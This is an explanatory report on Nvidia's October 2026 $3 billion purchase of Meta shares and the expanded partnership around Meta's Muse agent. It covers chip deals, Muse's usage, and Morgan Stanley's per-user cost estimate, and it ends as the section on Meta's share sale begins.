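# Nvidia's $3 billion investment in Meta and the expanded Muse partnership of October 2026

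## What were Nvidia and Meta to each other before the deal?

Nvidia is a California company that designs the chips behind much of today's artificial intelligence. Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and makes nearly all its money from advertising. On October 26 and 27, 2026, Nvidia said it would buy $3 billion of Meta shares, and the two companies said they would work more closely on Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and the models behind it. The purchase revived an argument over whether chip makers are financing their own customers.

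Meta had bought Nvidia's hardware for years before the deal. In February 2026, the two companies announced a multiyear partnership covering several generations of chips. That agreement already included some of what sounded new in October, so it is the baseline for judging what the October deal added.

### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia's main product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. To draw one frame of a video game, a GPU calculates the colors of thousands of pixels at once. GPUs also suit AI models, which consist largely of simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel. A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor that every computer has. In an AI server, the CPUs manage the system and the GPUs handle the AI calculations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026).

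Nvidia names its chips after scientists. Blackwell and the newer Rubin are generations of GPU, while Grace and the newer Vera are CPUs. Vera Rubin is a data-center platform that combines Vera CPUs, Rubin GPUs and networking chips.

The networking matters because one GPU is far too small to train a large model. Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet switches and its InfiniBand equipment pass data among thousands of GPUs so they can work on a single job. Nvidia also writes the software through which programmers use the chips. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia's advantage has always been the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, rather than the chips themselves.

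Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, the day before the first news of the Meta deal. That was up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter and $57.0 billion a year earlier. Net income was $65.3 billion. At that rate, Nvidia earns the $3 billion it agreed to invest in Meta in a little over four days. Gross margin was 74.8%, so about $75 of every $100 in sales remained after the direct cost of the goods.

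Data center products brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion third-quarter revenue, or about 93%, according to Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026). The largest data center buyers are the "hyperscalers", a handful of companies with enormous data centers, a term that normally includes Meta. They accounted for $60.1 billion of that data center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That page is an automated summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, so the split deserves a little caution.

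Jensen Huang, the Nvidia co-founder who was chief executive when the company made both agreements with Meta, resigned in November 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and told investors that Nvidia's commitment to customers would not change. Kerravala reports a chip roadmap that includes Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a generation called Feynman in 2028. Because Nvidia plans a new product every year, a customer that signs a multiyear agreement is partly committing to chips that don't exist yet.

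### Why an advertising company buys so many chips

Meta depends almost entirely on advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, ads brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue, or almost 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

A good part of that money comes from AI models that choose which ads each person sees. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that such systems have to find and rank thousands of ads within milliseconds, while processing millions of candidates per second.

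The models need computing power for both training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) from data. For an ads model, this means working through a huge record of which ads people clicked or ignored, and adjusting the parameters until the model's predictions improve. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request or carry out a task, such as scoring the shoe ads that one person might see. Unlike a training run, which eventually ends, inference continues for as long as people use the product, and its cost rises with the number of users.

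Meta's largest ads model is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM. Meta (2025) described it as modeled on large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots. Ads models process records of behavior as well as text, but they have grown to about the size of language models and need similar hardware. GEM now trains on several thousand of the latest GPUs, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026).

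According to the same article, Meta's engineers doubled the efficiency of GEM's training, but the chips still did only 20–25% of the arithmetic they could do in theory. The rest of their capacity is lost while they wait for data or do other work. This helps to explain why Meta wants engineering help from Nvidia as well as chips. Over 12 months, Meta also quadrupled the computation used to train GEM. If both gains came in the same period, better use of the chips accounted for one doubling, and more chips, faster chips or longer runs accounted for the other.

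Meta says its work on GEM and related models raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted) by 15.7%, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains*. An earlier round, in the last quarter of 2025, had raised clicks by 3.5%. Both sets of figures are Meta's own. In the earlier round, Meta doubled the number of GPUs and changed the model's design at the same time, so the effect of the extra GPUs can't be separated from that of the new design. Still, even small gains can fund a lot of hardware, because each 1% increase in Meta's $63 billion of quarterly advertising revenue adds about $630 million.

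Bigger models also cost more to run. Meta (2026) calls this an "inference trilemma" because a more complex model needs more computing and memory, but must still answer quickly and at a cost the company can afford for billions of people. It is unclear how much of the world's spending on Nvidia chips goes to training and how much to inference, because Nvidia doesn't report them separately, as Blackwood points out.

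Advertising is no longer the only reason for the purchases. Meta also builds AI agents, including Muse, which it launched in September 2026. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. An agent could move a dental appointment, for example, by reading the user's calendar, writing to the dentist and changing the entry. Each step takes at least one round of inference, and often several.

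Meta's capital expenditure was $34.91 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets, such as data centers and the GPUs inside them, and excludes running costs such as electricity. Xinhua puts Meta's free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, at minus $2.12 billion. That implies the business produced about $32.8 billion in cash, slightly less than its capital expenditure. A year earlier, free cash flow had been $10.63 billion.

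Meta's spending plans also grew during 2026. Early in the year, it expected to spend as much as $135 billion on AI infrastructure, nearly double the previous year's amount, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia lands massive Meta deal and pushes into CPU market*. By October, it forecast capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion. Only part of this goes to Nvidia, with the rest going to buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips. Meta doesn't publish the breakdown.

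### The February 2026 partnership

Meta was buying from Nvidia well before 2026. In 2022, Nvidia described a research supercomputer at Meta with 6,080 Nvidia A100 GPUs connected by an Nvidia InfiniBand network. In 2025, Nvidia announced Spectrum-X Ethernet switches for Meta's and Oracle's networks.

The agreement of February 17, 2026 was much larger. In a post that day, which TechSpot reproduced, Nvidia referred to "millions of NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin GPUs". Even two million would be more than 300 times the number in the 2022 supercomputer, and each of the newer chips is far more powerful than an A100. Meta called it a multi-year and "multi-generational" partnership and said it would support training, inference and the core business, which in practice means advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would build clusters on the Vera Rubin platform, so that platform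 was already part of the plan eight months before the October announcement.

The CPUs were the more unusual part. Nvidia had introduced Grace in 2023 as a companion to its AI chips, and Meta would be the first company to deploy large numbers of Grace CPUs on their own, in servers without GPUs that do the ordinary work of a data center. In a Reuters report, *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026), Ian Buck, who ran Nvidia's business with hyperscalers, said that Grace could use half the power for some common tasks, such as running databases. This was the seller's own claim, but power is a large expense for a company with Meta's data centers. Reuters also saw a push into chips for AI agents, which need a lot of ordinary computing between calls to the model.

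Vera CPUs were to follow in 2027, possibly at scale. Buck said Meta had already tried some of its work on them, with promising results. In November 2026, an Nvidia release carried in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* listed Meta among the companies building with Vera CPUs.

Meta said it had adopted Spectrum-X for networking across its infrastructure, which largely extended what had been announced in 2025. SiliconANGLE's account of the deal also includes InfiniBand.

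Meta also adopted Nvidia's Confidential Computing for WhatsApp. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but an AI feature that summarizes a conversation on a server has to work on unencrypted text. Confidential Computing is meant to keep that text private while the server processes it. The companies planned to extend it to "emerging use cases" elsewhere in Meta's products, but TechSpot found that neither would say which.

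Finally, engineers from both companies were to tune Meta's AI models and Nvidia's hardware to each other. SiliconANGLE believed that the models included one code-named Avocado, Meta's planned successor to Llama 4, a language model that had disappointed many people. So joint work on Meta's leading models also began before October.

### What the February agreement left undisclosed

Neither company gave a price. The Decoder cited two outside guesses. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, thought the deal would be worth billions of dollars, while the technology site The Register expected it to bring Nvidia tens of billions. SiliconANGLE reported that analysts also expected tens of billions. The higher guess is much more plausible for an order of millions of top-end GPUs, because two million would cost $20 billion even at $10,000 each, a deliberately low price chosen for illustration.

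The quantities are just as vague. "Millions" could mean two million or nine million, and the companies did not say how many would be Blackwell and how many Rubin, or when they would arrive. SiliconANGLE wrote of a "similar number" of Grace CPUs, but neither Meta's announcement nor the Reuters report gives a CPU count. It is also unclear how much of the total Meta had firmly ordered and how much it only intended to buy. Nvidia's October statement that Meta plans an "expanded deployment" of Vera Rubin is therefore hard to assess, because nobody outside the two companies can say how large the original deployment was going to be.

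Meta was Nvidia's customer, and the payments described in Meta's announcement went from Meta to Nvidia. The announcement included no investment by Nvidia in Meta, and it did not make Nvidia the only supplier. Reuters noted at the time that Meta was developing its own AI chips and talking to Google about using Google's.

Nvidia has never disclosed how much Meta pays it. Reuters reported that Meta was widely believed to be one of four customers that together made up 61% of Nvidia's revenue in its most recent fiscal quarter. Nvidia's latest published quarter at that point had $57.0 billion in revenue, so the four would have accounted for about $35 billion, an average of some $8.7 billion each. Their purchases surely differed, and Meta's place among them is unconfirmed. But if Meta's purchases were anywhere near that average, it was spending more with Nvidia every quarter than the $3 billion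 Nvidia later put into its shares.

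## What did the two companies announce in October 2026?

Nvidia (2026) announced its $3 billion purchase of Meta shares in a press release titled *NVIDIA and Meta to Expand Collaboration on Muse* and dated October 26. The release covers the purchase in one sentence, and the rest is about engineering and hardware. It lists some things the companies "will" do, some that Meta "intends" to do, and some that the companies will only "consider".

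The verbs in the press release are a fair guide to how settled each item was, because lawyers usually check the wording before a listed company publishes it. But a press release is not a contract, so even "will" doesn't oblige Meta to order any chips.

### What the companies said they will do

The investment is the firmest item in the announcement. "NVIDIA will invest $3 billion in Meta's equity offering", the company wrote, without stating any conditions, a share price, or which of the two kinds of stock on sale that week it would buy. But because Nvidia was buying in a public offering, its purchase could not go through until the offering closed, which Meta expected to happen on Thursday, October 29. Closing usually comes a few days after a company sets the price, and it depends on routine conditions, such as the delivery of legal documents and the business not suffering a sudden disaster.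 When the release came out, Nvidia had publicly promised to buy the shares but did not yet own them.

The companies also said they will expand their work on Muse and the Muse models to improve training and inference performance, but they set no target or deadline. The February agreement already included joint engineering of this kind, so almost any further work would count as an expansion. The work could still be worth a lot of money. If the Muse models leave as much of their chips' capacity idle as Meta's largest ads model does, better software could replace many extra chips.

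The wording on cost is a little softer. The companies "intend" to work together on improving total cost of ownership, which is everything a computing system costs over its life, including purchase, power, cooling and operation. A system with a lower purchase price can cost more overall. With invented numbers, a $4 million system that uses $1 million of electricity over its life costs less than a $3.5 million system that uses $2 million of electricity for the same work. Nvidia sells expensive, efficient chips, so it naturally prefers this measure to the purchase price, but Meta also has good reason to use it because its power bills are large.

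Meta "will also deploy" two Nvidia networking products, Spectrum-X Ethernet and BlueField-4. The firm wording adds little for Spectrum-X, because Meta was already using it in February. BlueField-4 is a processor that handles networking, storage and security work so that a server's main chips don't have to, and it seems to be an addition to the February list.

### What Meta intends to do

The wording is weaker for the Vera Rubin platform, the hardware that would bring Nvidia the most money. According to the release, Meta "intends to expand the deployment" of Nvidia equipment, including Vera Rubin and the Vera CPUs, to run new AI agents. The bullet points at the top of the release make the plan sound firmer than the full text does, with "Meta to expand" in place of "intends".

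By October, plans for large-scale deployment of the Vera CPUs had still advanced from a possibility to an intention. In February, deployment on that scale was only something that might happen in 2027, according to w.media's *Meta and NVIDIA expand AI infrastructure partnership* (2026).

It is less clear whether Meta already had much Vera Rubin equipment to expand. Three weeks later, Nvidia's quarterly filing listed CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's OCI and Nebius as companies where its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, was shipping, according to secwatch.observer. Meta was not among them, but all five rent computing power to other companies, so the list may cover only cloud providers. Meta's absence therefore doesn't prove that it had no Vera Rubin systems, though the deployment it was "expanding" may have barely begun.

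Intentions can also change when the people in charge do. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Huang, whom Nvidia quoted in the release, was gone by the November 17 earnings call.

### What they may explore

The least certain items are two pieces of Nvidia software for AI agents: OpenShell, a framework for running agents under set limits, and Sentry, a tool for monitoring how they behave. The companies "will also consider" working together on these, which doesn't commit Meta to using either one. Reuters paraphrased this, accurately enough, as "may also explore" in a report that the Utah broadcaster KSL ran as *Nvidia, Meta deepen AI ties with $3 billion investment deal*.

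The summary at the top of the release is unclear about what Sentry does. It refers to "agency security", presumably meaning the security of agents, and mentions Sentry together with "structured, unstructured and graph data processing". This could mean that Sentry handles all those kinds of data, or that data processing is a separate idea for the companies to look into. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai took the first reading in *英伟达与Meta宣布将扩大在Muse及其系列模型上的合作* (2026). The second seems more likely, because the main text describes Sentry only as a tool for monitoring agents.

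### How the announcement unfolded

Meta's share sale became public well before Nvidia confirmed that it was taking part. *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) reported the sale at 8:34 a.m. New York time on Monday, about an hour before the stock market opened.

Of that $95 billion, Meta launched $35 billion that Monday, made up of $22.5 billion of Class A common stock and 250 million depositary shares, which are slices of a preferred stock that later turns into common stock. The depositary shares were worth $12.5 billion at the $50 price Meta set that night. About $60 billion more was to come from a new class of nonvoting shares. Meta had not agreed terms for those sales and did not expect them to begin before the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026).

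Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had together expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta stock, MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) reported at 5:45 pm in New York. AMD sells GPUs that compete with Nvidia's, and Broadcom helps companies design their own AI chips. The interest was nonbinding, so any of the three could still buy less than it had indicated, or nothing. Meta's filing did not divide the $5 billion among them, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026).

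Meta (2026) announced the pricing at 10:01 pm California time that night. It had raised the common stock sale from $22.5 billion to $25 billion, at $625 a share, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026) reported. Because of that increase, some accounts give a total of $95 billion and others $97.5 billion. Both totals include $60 billion of sales planned for 2027 or later, but Meta had priced only $37.5 billion.

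Nvidia's release came 51 minutes after Meta's, based on the time of 1:52 am Eastern given in 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026). By then it was already Tuesday in New York and Tuesday afternoon in Beijing.

| Event | California | New York | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman reports Meta's share sale | Mon, 5:34 am | Mon, 8:34 am | Mon, 8:34 pm |
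| Meta announces the pricing | Mon, 10:01 pm | Tue, 1:01 am | Tue, 1:01 pm |
| Nvidia announces its investment | Mon, 10:52 pm | Tue, 1:52 am | Tue, 1:52 pm |
| KSL posts the Reuters report | Mon, 11:07 pm | Tue, 2:07 am | Tue, 2:07 pm |

This is why sources disagree about the date. Nvidia and Meta used the California date, Monday, October 26, on their releases. Reuters wrote that the companies had spoken "on Tuesday", as did most news organizations outside California. The news agency dpa-AFX used both dates. *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026) put Meta's pricing on Monday, and *NVIDIA To Invest $3 Bln In Meta; To Expand Muse AI Partnership* (2026) put Nvidia's announcement on Tuesday, although the two were less than an hour apart. Either date is correct for the Nvidia deal, as long as the time zone is clear.

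By October 28, AMD had joined Nvidia in planning to buy Meta shares, for a combined $4 billion, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA, AMD и Broadcom купят акции Meta на $5 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of SiliconANGLE's reporting. Since Nvidia's share was $3 billion, this implies $1 billion from AMD. The headline includes Broadcom in a $5 billion total, but the article describes Broadcom only as interested.

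The closing was planned for October 29, but because of the way Meta sold the common stock, the cash from that part could arrive as late as November 19, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026).

### What the companies did not disclose

The announcement doesn't give the number of chips, the value of any order or any delivery dates, so an outsider can't tell whether the expansion is large or small. It would be consistent with Meta adding ten racks of Vera Rubin systems or ten thousand, next month or in 2028.

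The February agreement had the same gaps, and Sherwood News noted at the time that its press release set out no contractual obligation for Meta to buy anything. The companies had still not filled these gaps by October.

In November Nvidia reported that its supply commitments, the amounts it has promised to pay its suppliers, had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia was clearly preparing for many more sales, but the summary of its filing has no separate figure for Meta.

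The companies also claimed "frontier-level benchmark performance" and "surging consumer downloads" for Muse but gave no figures for either, as TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia* (2026) pointed out. They gave no baseline for the promised improvements in speed and cost, so it will be hard to tell later whether the joint work succeeded.

Nvidia did not say that Meta had to buy chips in return for the $3 billion investment, or that it would invest only if Meta bought them. This is the most important omission. Nvidia introduced the investment with the words "In addition", after the paragraph about hardware. Meta said it would use the money from the depositary shares for "general corporate purposes", which could cover almost anything, including Nvidia's chips. The two companies could still have a private understanding, but a claim that the investment paid for a particular order would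 need evidence from elsewhere.

### Headlines that went too far

Some of the coverage reported these intentions as completed deals. The headline of Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA Bets $3 Billion On Meta*, ended "As Muse AI Moves To Vera Rubin". The companies announced no such move and gave no date for one, though Muse probably will run on Vera Rubin systems at some point, since the release connects the platform with AI agents. They said only that Muse already uses Nvidia infrastructure, without specifying which generation of chips. Lilly's article is more careful and says Meta intends to expand its deployment.

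Nvidia is investing the $3 billion in Meta shares, and the price of any chips is unknown. TechRadar's *Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips are heading to Meta* (Udinmwen, 2026) could easily be misread as saying that Meta is paying $3 billion for chips, because the headline continues "in a $3bn deal". The page's other title, about Nvidia investing in Meta's share offering, describes the deal correctly.

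24/7 Wall St. made the strongest claim, and probably the most misleading one for investors. It wrote that Meta "commits" to expanding its use of four Nvidia products and that the deal "locks in demand" for them. "Commits" is a fair paraphrase of "will deploy", the wording used for Spectrum-X and BlueField-4. But Meta stated only an intention for Vera Rubin and the Vera CPUs, which are likely to cost far more. Locked-in demand would normally mean a minimum order or a cancellation penalty, and the companies announced neither.

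## What is Muse, and what does it cost to run?

Muse is Meta's name for both an AI agent and the models that run it. The agent carries out tasks in a person's email, calendar, shopping and other accounts. The models also run several other Meta products. Most people pay nothing for the agent, and in October 2026 Meta was still losing money on it because it needs so much computing.

### The Muse agent

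Meta calls the agent Hatch internally. The company modeled it on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, according to KSL. 龙 reports in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Mark Zuckerberg and two colleagues first built a version at home from open-source tools. They decided that billions of people might want one if they didn't have to buy a separate computer for it or type commands into a terminal.

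Meta runs each Muse agent on its own virtual machine in the company's cloud (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer inside a shared server. The user sees only a chat window that looks like a text-message thread.

Meta launched the agent on September 8, 2026. Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that sign-ups opened first to iPhone and Android users in the United States, while other accounts include Canada from the first day. Six weeks later, Muse was still available only in those two countries. Zuckerberg said Meta had not released it worldwide partly because it uses so much computing power, according to IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026).

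Muse has a free tier with 100 million tokens a week, a $20-a-month Power tier with 500 million and a $100-a-month Maximum tier with 3 billion. These figures come from 董, in *用户增速骤降62%，摩根士丹利测算Muse每用户月成本最高130美元*, another Wallstreetcn article. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, so even the free allowance equals the text of several hundred novels a week. An agent can use a surprisingly large share of that.

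### How many people use it

The research firm Sensor Tower counted more than 5 million downloads of the agent by September 30, its 22nd day, according to 李 in *发布23天引爆消费级Agent！大摩深度解读“Muse 6大焦点问题”*. ChatGPT's app took 56 days to reach that number. By early October, Sensor Tower's count had risen to 6.6 million, according to 董.

On Meta's October 21 earnings call, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). This count differs from the number of downloads because some people download an app and never set it up, and others use Muse on the web or inside WhatsApp.

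About 25% of the people who have set up Muse use it on any given day, according to the translated transcript in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). That implies about 2.5 million daily users, in line with the outside estimates from early October that 董 collected: 1.8 million from Sensor Tower, 2.18 million from Similarweb and 2.73 million from TickerTrends.

Zuckerberg also said that Muse had started at more than twice the level of Threads, Meta's rival to X. In the transcript, this comparison is about how many people keep coming back. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes it straight after the 10 million figure, which makes it look like a claim about sign-ups. That reading makes less sense, because Threads had 100 million sign-ups in its first week.

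Muse's growth appeared to slow in early October. TickerTrends estimates that Muse gained about 198,000 daily users each day between September 15 and 22, but about 74,000 a day in the week to October 6, a fall of 62%. Hunterbrook Media published this analysis. Morgan Stanley didn't produce it, although 董's headline puts the fall next to a cost estimate from the bank. 董 notes that the data came from an organization with a disclosed short position, so it stood to profit if the share price fell.

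That is a reason for caution, but Meta's own figures don't contradict the slowdown. If Muse had kept adding 74,000 users a day to the 2.73 million daily users TickerTrends counted, it would have had about 3.8 million by October 21. Meta's numbers imply only about 2.5 million, so either TickerTrends counted too many users or growth slowed further.

### The Muse models

Meta began releasing its new generation of models in April 2026, starting with Muse Spark, which was the model behind the agent when the agent launched in September. By then Meta had also released Muse Glimmer. On the October call, Zuckerberg listed Spark 1.2 and 1.3, Muse Code, a voice version and Muse Spark Open as other releases from the preceding months, but gave no dates. Glimmer and Spark Open are "open-weight" models, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own hardware.

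Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a single GPU, and can take in more than 120,000 tokens at once, according to Nvidia. It is a "dense" model, which means it uses every parameter for every token, while many larger models use only some of theirs to reduce computation. Nvidia argues that the dense design makes Glimmer's speed more predictable, which helps when an agent must complete many steps in a row.

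Meta launched Muse Wonder next, no later than October 12, when Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, discussed the launch in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). It is probably the model Zuckerberg called "Watermelon" in a September interview, which 虎嗅网 translated in *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026). He said then that Watermelon was larger than its predecessors and would be out soon.

Meta (2026) calls Wonder "our first frontier model", meaning one of the most capable available. Its managers told investors that Wonder was comparable to ChatGPT and Claude at coding and other tasks (杨, *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购，超半数分配给长期投资者及现有股东*). Forlini (2026), writing from outside Meta, supports the claim in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*. Neither is a test result, though, and Zuckerberg claimed less on the call, saying that Wonder was among the best on many of the abilities that matter for a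 personal assistant. A model can be very good at those and still trail its rivals in other areas, such as mathematics.

Meta also says that the agent gave better answers and people used it more once it had Wonder. As of October, two more models were coming, one larger than Wonder and one lighter but about as capable. The lighter model could matter more for the agent's costs.

### Why an agent uses more computing than a chatbot

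A chatbot's server usually runs the model once per message, to read the conversation and write an answer. Asking an agent to move a dental appointment starts a much longer process.

First, the agent needs many model calls. The model can't access the calendar directly, so it writes a short instruction to a calendar tool and stops. Other software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model may then search the user's email for the dentist's address, open the booking page, pick a time, change the calendar and check the result.

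The model also has to process much of the same text repeatedly. It retains nothing between calls, so each call must include the request, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and all the earlier results. Calendar entries added before the second call, for example, are still included in the tenth. Servers can save work by caching, which means storing the calculations for text the model has already processed. This can cut the cost considerably, but the stored data takes up scarce GPU memory.

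The virtual machine loads web pages and runs programs, which is mostly CPU work. It takes up server capacity even while the model is idle.

An agent can also work while its user is asleep. 龙 reports that Muse has what Zuckerberg calls a "heartbeat", which starts the agent at regular intervals to check the user's goals and move tasks along. Muse also writes code in the background, and at night it reviews the day's work and updates its memory. Part of an agent's computing bill therefore keeps growing even when its user types nothing, whereas a chatbot's bill depends mostly on how much people type.

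### One task in tokens

This example uses assumed numbers to show how the total builds up. Suppose moving the appointment takes 12 model calls. The first call reads 8,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions, memory and the request. The model writes 300 tokens in each call and the tool then returns 1,700, so each call reads 2,000 more tokens than the one before. For comparison, suppose a chatbot reads 2,000 tokens and writes a 300-token answer.

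| | Chatbot answer | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 12 |
| Tokens read in the first call | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens read in the last call | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Tokens read in all calls | 2,000 | 228,000 |
| Tokens written | 300 | 3,600 |
| Total | 2,300 | 231,600 |

The agent's task takes about 100 times as many tokens as the chatbot's answer. Most of those tokens are repeats, because the whole record of the task is only about 30,000 tokens long. Caching would therefore make the cost difference smaller than 100 to 1.

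If the first call reads C tokens and each later call reads d more than the last, n calls read nC + d × n(n − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. With 24 calls instead of 12, the agent would read 744,000 tokens, more than three times as many. An agent that takes twice as many steps as it needs is therefore very expensive.

### Morgan Stanley's estimate

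Morgan Stanley estimated the cost of serving a Muse user at $3 to $130 a month, depending mainly on how many tokens the person uses. The $130 in the headlines is the top of that range. The bank's base case is $37.12 a month, or about $445 a year, for someone who uses 25% of the free allowance.

The estimate, by a team under the analyst Brian Nowak, has two main parts. For the GPUs, the team imagined a one-gigawatt data center with 410,256 chips from Nvidia's GB300 systems, part of the Blackwell generation. It assumed that each GPU processes 3,500 tokens a second and is busy 75% of the time, so the site processes about 34,000 trillion tokens a year. The team then divided the site's yearly cost of $7.63 billion by that number to get about 22.5 cents per million tokens.

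To estimate CPU costs, the team assumed that each session runs a virtual machine for about 10 minutes, at the list price that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges for a similar machine. The base-case user has 20 sessions a day and uses 108 million tokens a month, or 180,000 tokens a session, which is close to the number for the dental appointment above.

董's account has enough detail to rebuild the base case for a 30-day month:

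| Cost | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 108 million tokens at $0.225 per million | $24.30 |
| Virtual machine | 600 sessions of 10 minutes at $0.1217 an hour | $12.17 |
| Storage | 7.5 gigabytes | $0.60 |
| Total | | $37.07 |

The estimate is within five cents of the bank's figure. GPU time makes up about two thirds of the estimate, so it depends most on the price of a token.

The true average is probably lower than $37. Nowak considers the figure close to an upper limit, because Meta wouldn't pay AWS list prices for all its virtual machines. Twenty sessions a day is also a lot when only a quarter of users open the product on a given day, unless many of those sessions are background work. And the estimate applies a single price to all tokens, although rereading cached text costs much less than writing new text.

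The price of a token also depends heavily on the model. Nvidia reports that Glimmer, a small model, runs at more than 20,000 tokens a second on one Blackwell Ultra GPU, nearly six times the speed in Morgan Stanley's estimate. This is the chip maker's own figure under favorable conditions, and a large model such as Wonder would presumably be much slower. Still, the result suggests how much Meta could save by giving easy tasks to a small model.

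At Morgan Stanley's token price, someone who used the entire free allowance would cost Meta about $97 a month in GPU time alone. 董 calculates that a Power subscriber who used their full allowance would pay $20 and cost Meta $488, while a Maximum subscriber would pay $100 and cost $2,925. Few people are likely to come close to these limits, but a subscription doesn't guarantee Meta a profit.

Morgan Stanley compares the $445 annual cost with the roughly $70 a year that Meta earns from its average user worldwide. The comparison is a little unfair while Muse is available only in the US and Canada. Zuckerberg put Meta's revenue per American user at "several hundreds of dollars annually", so the gap in the US is much smaller. But Meta already earns that money without Muse and needs it for other things, so Muse has to bring in additional revenue.

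Muse's total cost is manageable for now. At $445 a year each, TickerTrends' 2.73 million daily users would cost about $1.2 billion a year. A billion daily users would cost $445 billion, far more than the $256 billion in revenue that Morgan Stanley expected Meta to make in 2026. 董 estimates that serving that many users would take about 38 gigawatts of GB300 systems, while Meta designed its flagship Hyperion site for about 5 gigawatts. Meta can't take Muse to the billions of people Zuckerberg has in mind unless the cost per user falls far below the base case.

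### How Meta expects to make money from Muse

On the October call, Zuckerberg didn't dispute that Muse was expensive. According to Osmonbekov, Meta plans to keep it free for most people and charge businesses a fee when the agent helps them complete a sale. People who want more tokens or the most advanced models can pay for a subscription, and so can businesses.

The early shopping figures are encouraging. More than a quarter of users do something related to shopping, and the average order, including travel, is over $200. Meta hasn't built a business on this yet. With a hypothetical 2% fee, it would earn $4 on a $200 order, so a user who cost $445 a year would have to place about 111 orders a year through Muse to cover that cost. If the cost fell to a tenth of that, about 11 orders would be enough.

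Zuckerberg said Meta expects Muse's computing efficiency to rise more than tenfold over the next year, by about October 2027, according to the transcript in 东方财富网. He said the product could make a profit once its revenue had grown, and a large one if efficiency kept improving quickly for several years. A tenfold gain would reduce the cost in Morgan Stanley's base case to about $3.70 a month, or $45 a year, which is less than even Meta's worldwide average revenue per user.

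This is ambitious but may be possible, because several savings multiply together. Newer hardware can lower the cost of a token, the lighter model could do the same work with less computing, and Muse could take fewer steps. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, which would let Muse deal directly with a store's agent instead of clicking through its website. In the example above, cutting the task from 12 calls to 6 would reduce the tokens read from 228,000 to 78,000.

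The target doesn't specify whether the gain is per token, per task or per user. If each token became 10 times cheaper but each person used four times as many, the cost per person would fall by 60% rather than 90%. Some increase in token use is likely, because Meta wants people to give the agent more to do.

Revenue from Muse may also take longer to arrive than the savings. Morgan Stanley doesn't expect substantial revenue before late 2027 or 2028, and Bank of America thinks it is unlikely before 2028. Khan (2026), in *Meta Earnings*, a note for the research firm Morningstar, is optimistic about Muse but leaves shopping fees and AI subscriptions out of the model used to value Meta. Revenue also depends on stores' cooperation. Amazon, which has about 40% of US online retail, blocked Muse on September 20, saying that the agent did not identify itself as AI and stored customers' login details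 without proper disclosure.

Zuckerberg told investors on October 21 that strong cash flow from Meta's core business would pay for Muse's expansion in the meantime, and Meta began selling shares on October 26.

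## Why was Meta selling shares?

Meta sold shares in October 2026 because its capital expenditure had overtaken the cash its business generated, and it had already signed contracts that would bring much larger bills in 2027 and beyond. At the end of September, it still had $82.45 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly, slightly more than its $80.92 billion of long-term debt, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026).

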